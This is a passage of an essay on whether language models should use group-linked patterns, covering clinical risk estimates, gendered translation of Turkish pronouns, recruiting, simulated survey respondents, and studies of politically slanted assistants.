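$$D\big(P(o \mid \text{all information}) \,\big\|\, P(o \mid \text{permitted information})\big).$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. (His published formula uses the inverse of this distance, which is probably a slip, because it would give the worst possible score to a model that completely ignored the forbidden information.) It is hard to decide what to permit, because an accurate pattern may be irrelevant to the decision, or relevant but unfair to use.

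A model that assists doctors should usually consider a patient's sex. Suppose that 12% of men and 6% of women with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack. Knowing the patient's sex then helps the model estimate the risk. But if guidelines recommend a test for anyone whose risk is above 2%, a model that recommends it only for men is wrong, because both groups are above that threshold.

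The difference in risk between men and women may also be wrong in the training text. If doctors miss half of women's heart attacks, their records will show a risk of 3% when the true risk is 6%, and a model that learns from those records will reassure women too readily. It is fair for a model to use a patient's sex if doing so improves that patient's care.

Ignoring which group a patient belongs to can also make care worse when the data about that group are poor. Wang and colleagues cite research in which adjusting clinical algorithms for race helped correct for racial differences in data quality. For example, a record that shows no family history of cancer is weaker evidence of low risk if doctors record family histories less thoroughly for that patient's group.

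Turkish uses the pronoun "o" for both "he" and "she", so an English translation of "o bir hemşire" ("he/she is a nurse") usually has to add a gender. Suppose 90% of nurses are women. A translation program that always writes "she" is right 90% of the time but wrong about every male nurse. If it writes "she" at random in 90% of cases, it is right only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) and still wrong about 90% of male nurses. Matching the real proportions is therefore less accurate than following the stereotype, and hardly any fairer to male nurses.

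The pattern is accurate but relevant only if the program has to guess. Wang and colleagues point to the option of showing users both translations, as Google has done for "o bir doktor" ("he/she is a doctor"). This works well for a single phrase. In a novel or a court document, the translator should look for the person's gender elsewhere in the text, or ask, because a guess could mislead readers who cannot tell that the original left the gender open.

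Using the pattern is hardest to justify when a model is helping a recruiter. A name may accurately suggest someone's gender or race, but neither is normally a qualification. Even if a name slightly predicted performance, perhaps because one group had attended better schools, the recruiter could look at the applicant's own education and experience. It would be unfair to mark down a well-qualified applicant because of a group's average.

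US law allows some exceptions, such as letting a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates for certain posts. But an employer with a lawful reason to consider religion can ask about it openly, so the assistant still has no reason to guess it from a surname.

### Simulating survey respondents

Some researchers want a model to reproduce the differences between groups. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed using language models in place of survey participants. They argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, each resembling the outlook of a particular group, and that a suitable prompt could select the right one. They called the resulting sets of simulated people "silicon samples".

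Researchers turned the backgrounds of thousands of real survey participants into first-person descriptions covering politics, race, gender, income and age. In one study, GPT-3 continued these descriptions by listing four words for Democrats or Republicans. The researchers then showed 2,873 people lists written by humans and by GPT-3. These people thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists.

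This method can correct for the unrepresentative mix of people who write online. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a person's background, then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

The model supplies $P(V \mid B)$, the probability that someone with a given background votes a certain way, and a representative survey supplies $P(B)$, the proportion of people with that background. But if the model's estimates of how a group votes are distorted, a representative mix of backgrounds won't correct them.

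Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, found distortions of this kind in four models from 2023. They compared the models with 3,200 people, some of whom answered as themselves and some of whom imitated another group. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration and told to answer as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. When the question was about life as a member of the group, the models' portrayals of people with impaired vision were closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of the four models).

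The likely reason is that online text rarely states who wrote it, and when a text does mention a group, the writer may well not belong to it. Giving the model a name typical of Black men, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those Black men gave themselves than using the label "Black man" did. The association between names and race is useful here, although a model helping a recruiter should ignore it.

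The same researchers argue that models also flatten groups, giving too narrow a range of answers. They attribute this to training, which rewards more likely text. But a model trained only to predict text should reproduce the full range, so fine-tuning or the sampling method seems a more likely cause.

Newer models can exaggerate the differences between groups instead. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models from Anthropic and Meta on questions from two large surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. It compared each model with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with a similar background. On the American survey, the best model only matched the table, at 58.9% correct. On the international survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time when they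 gave a single answer.

The researchers also measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}.$$

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. A company that used such answers to choose a target group would have chosen the wrong one in 50–72% of cases.

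Flattening differences within groups can cause this exaggeration of differences between them. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives trust banks, and the two groups are the same size. Politics explains only 1% of the variation. If a model gives every liberal and every conservative their group's most common answer, politics explains all the variation in its answers. Flattening can't account for the whole effect, because the exaggeration also appeared when the models gave a probability for every possible answer. Those probabilities closely matched the overall spread of American opinion, so a simulation can be useful for estimating opinion across a whole population and still misrepresent the groups within it.

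How a prompt describes a person can determine whether a model exaggerates or understates the differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared these differences in simulated surveys with the real ones. When the prompt gave only a person's country, the simulated differences were 184–501% of the real ones. When it added detailed attributes, such as beliefs and social life, they fell to 14–59%.

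On most measures, the detailed descriptions also came closest to each country's real answers, so a researcher who checked only those measures would have chosen the method that most flattened the differences between countries. Part of the flattening occurred because Chae and colleagues drew the detailed attributes from the same list for every country. Their measure of the differences between countries also ignores direction, so a simulation that swapped two countries' opinions could still score 100%.

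Researchers can also study a model's stereotypes for their own sake. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and others showed, according to Resnik, that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". Researchers can therefore use a text model to measure a society's stereotypes, though only those of the people whose writing is in the corpus. Dallas Card and others have since used language models to search political speeches for passages that describe immigrants in terms usually applied to vermin or disease. Debiasing a model could ruin it for this purpose, because it would no longer reflect the stereotypes in the text.

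### Biased assistants that improve judgement

A politically slanted assistant may sometimes help its users think. In 2025 Shiyang Lai and others reported randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from either a politically slanted or a neutral version of GPT-4o. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias. The benefits were larger when the assistant opposed their views. However, participants undervalued the partisan assistants and overvalued the neutral ones. Giving people two assistants, with leanings on either side of their own, closed this gap between perceived and actual usefulness.

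One explanation is that people defer to an assistant that seems neutral but argue with one that seems partisan. If so, the benefit depends on users noticing the slant and having time to respond to it. The researchers assigned assistants to participants, but people who choose their own may pick one that agrees with them and lose the benefit. Evaluating information better also doesn't imply making better decisions about values, such as how to divide a city's budget, where there is no correct answer to score against.

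In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, partisan chatbots moved people's budgets towards the chatbots' political bias, which shows the risk. But GeekWire quotes Jillian Fisher calling the effect "two sides of a coin", since a chatbot that can shift opinions might also help bridge political divides.

Companies have little commercial reason to offer assistants with opposing slants. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that more users trust models prompted to be neutral. Disclosing a slant could also make an assistant less useful when it is right. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about a chatbot's slant, the chatbot became less useful for correcting economic misconceptions.

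### Who bears the errors

Ferrara (2023), in *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, argues that a biased model can still be useful to people who know its limitations and allow for them. A bias may even draw attention to an inequality by reflecting real conditions. If biased models are used, he says, developers should disclose their data and methods, users need training, and experts should judge whether a model suits a particular task and keep checking its effects.

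This argument is most convincing when the user is the one harmed by a mistake. A labour economist who uses a model to study stereotypes in job advertisements can compare its output with employment data, and if she gets it wrong, the error weakens her own conclusions. The argument is weaker when mistakes harm someone else. Ferrara's own list of people whom biased models could harm includes job applicants, borrowers, patients and students, and they often don't choose the model or even know about it.

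The user may also have little reason to correct the bias. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects five qualified women for a post but leaves several other good candidates. The employer fills the post and may never notice, while the women lose their chance of the job. A disclosure to the employer helps the women only if the employer acts on it. The women would need to know that a model had assessed them and have a way to challenge the result.
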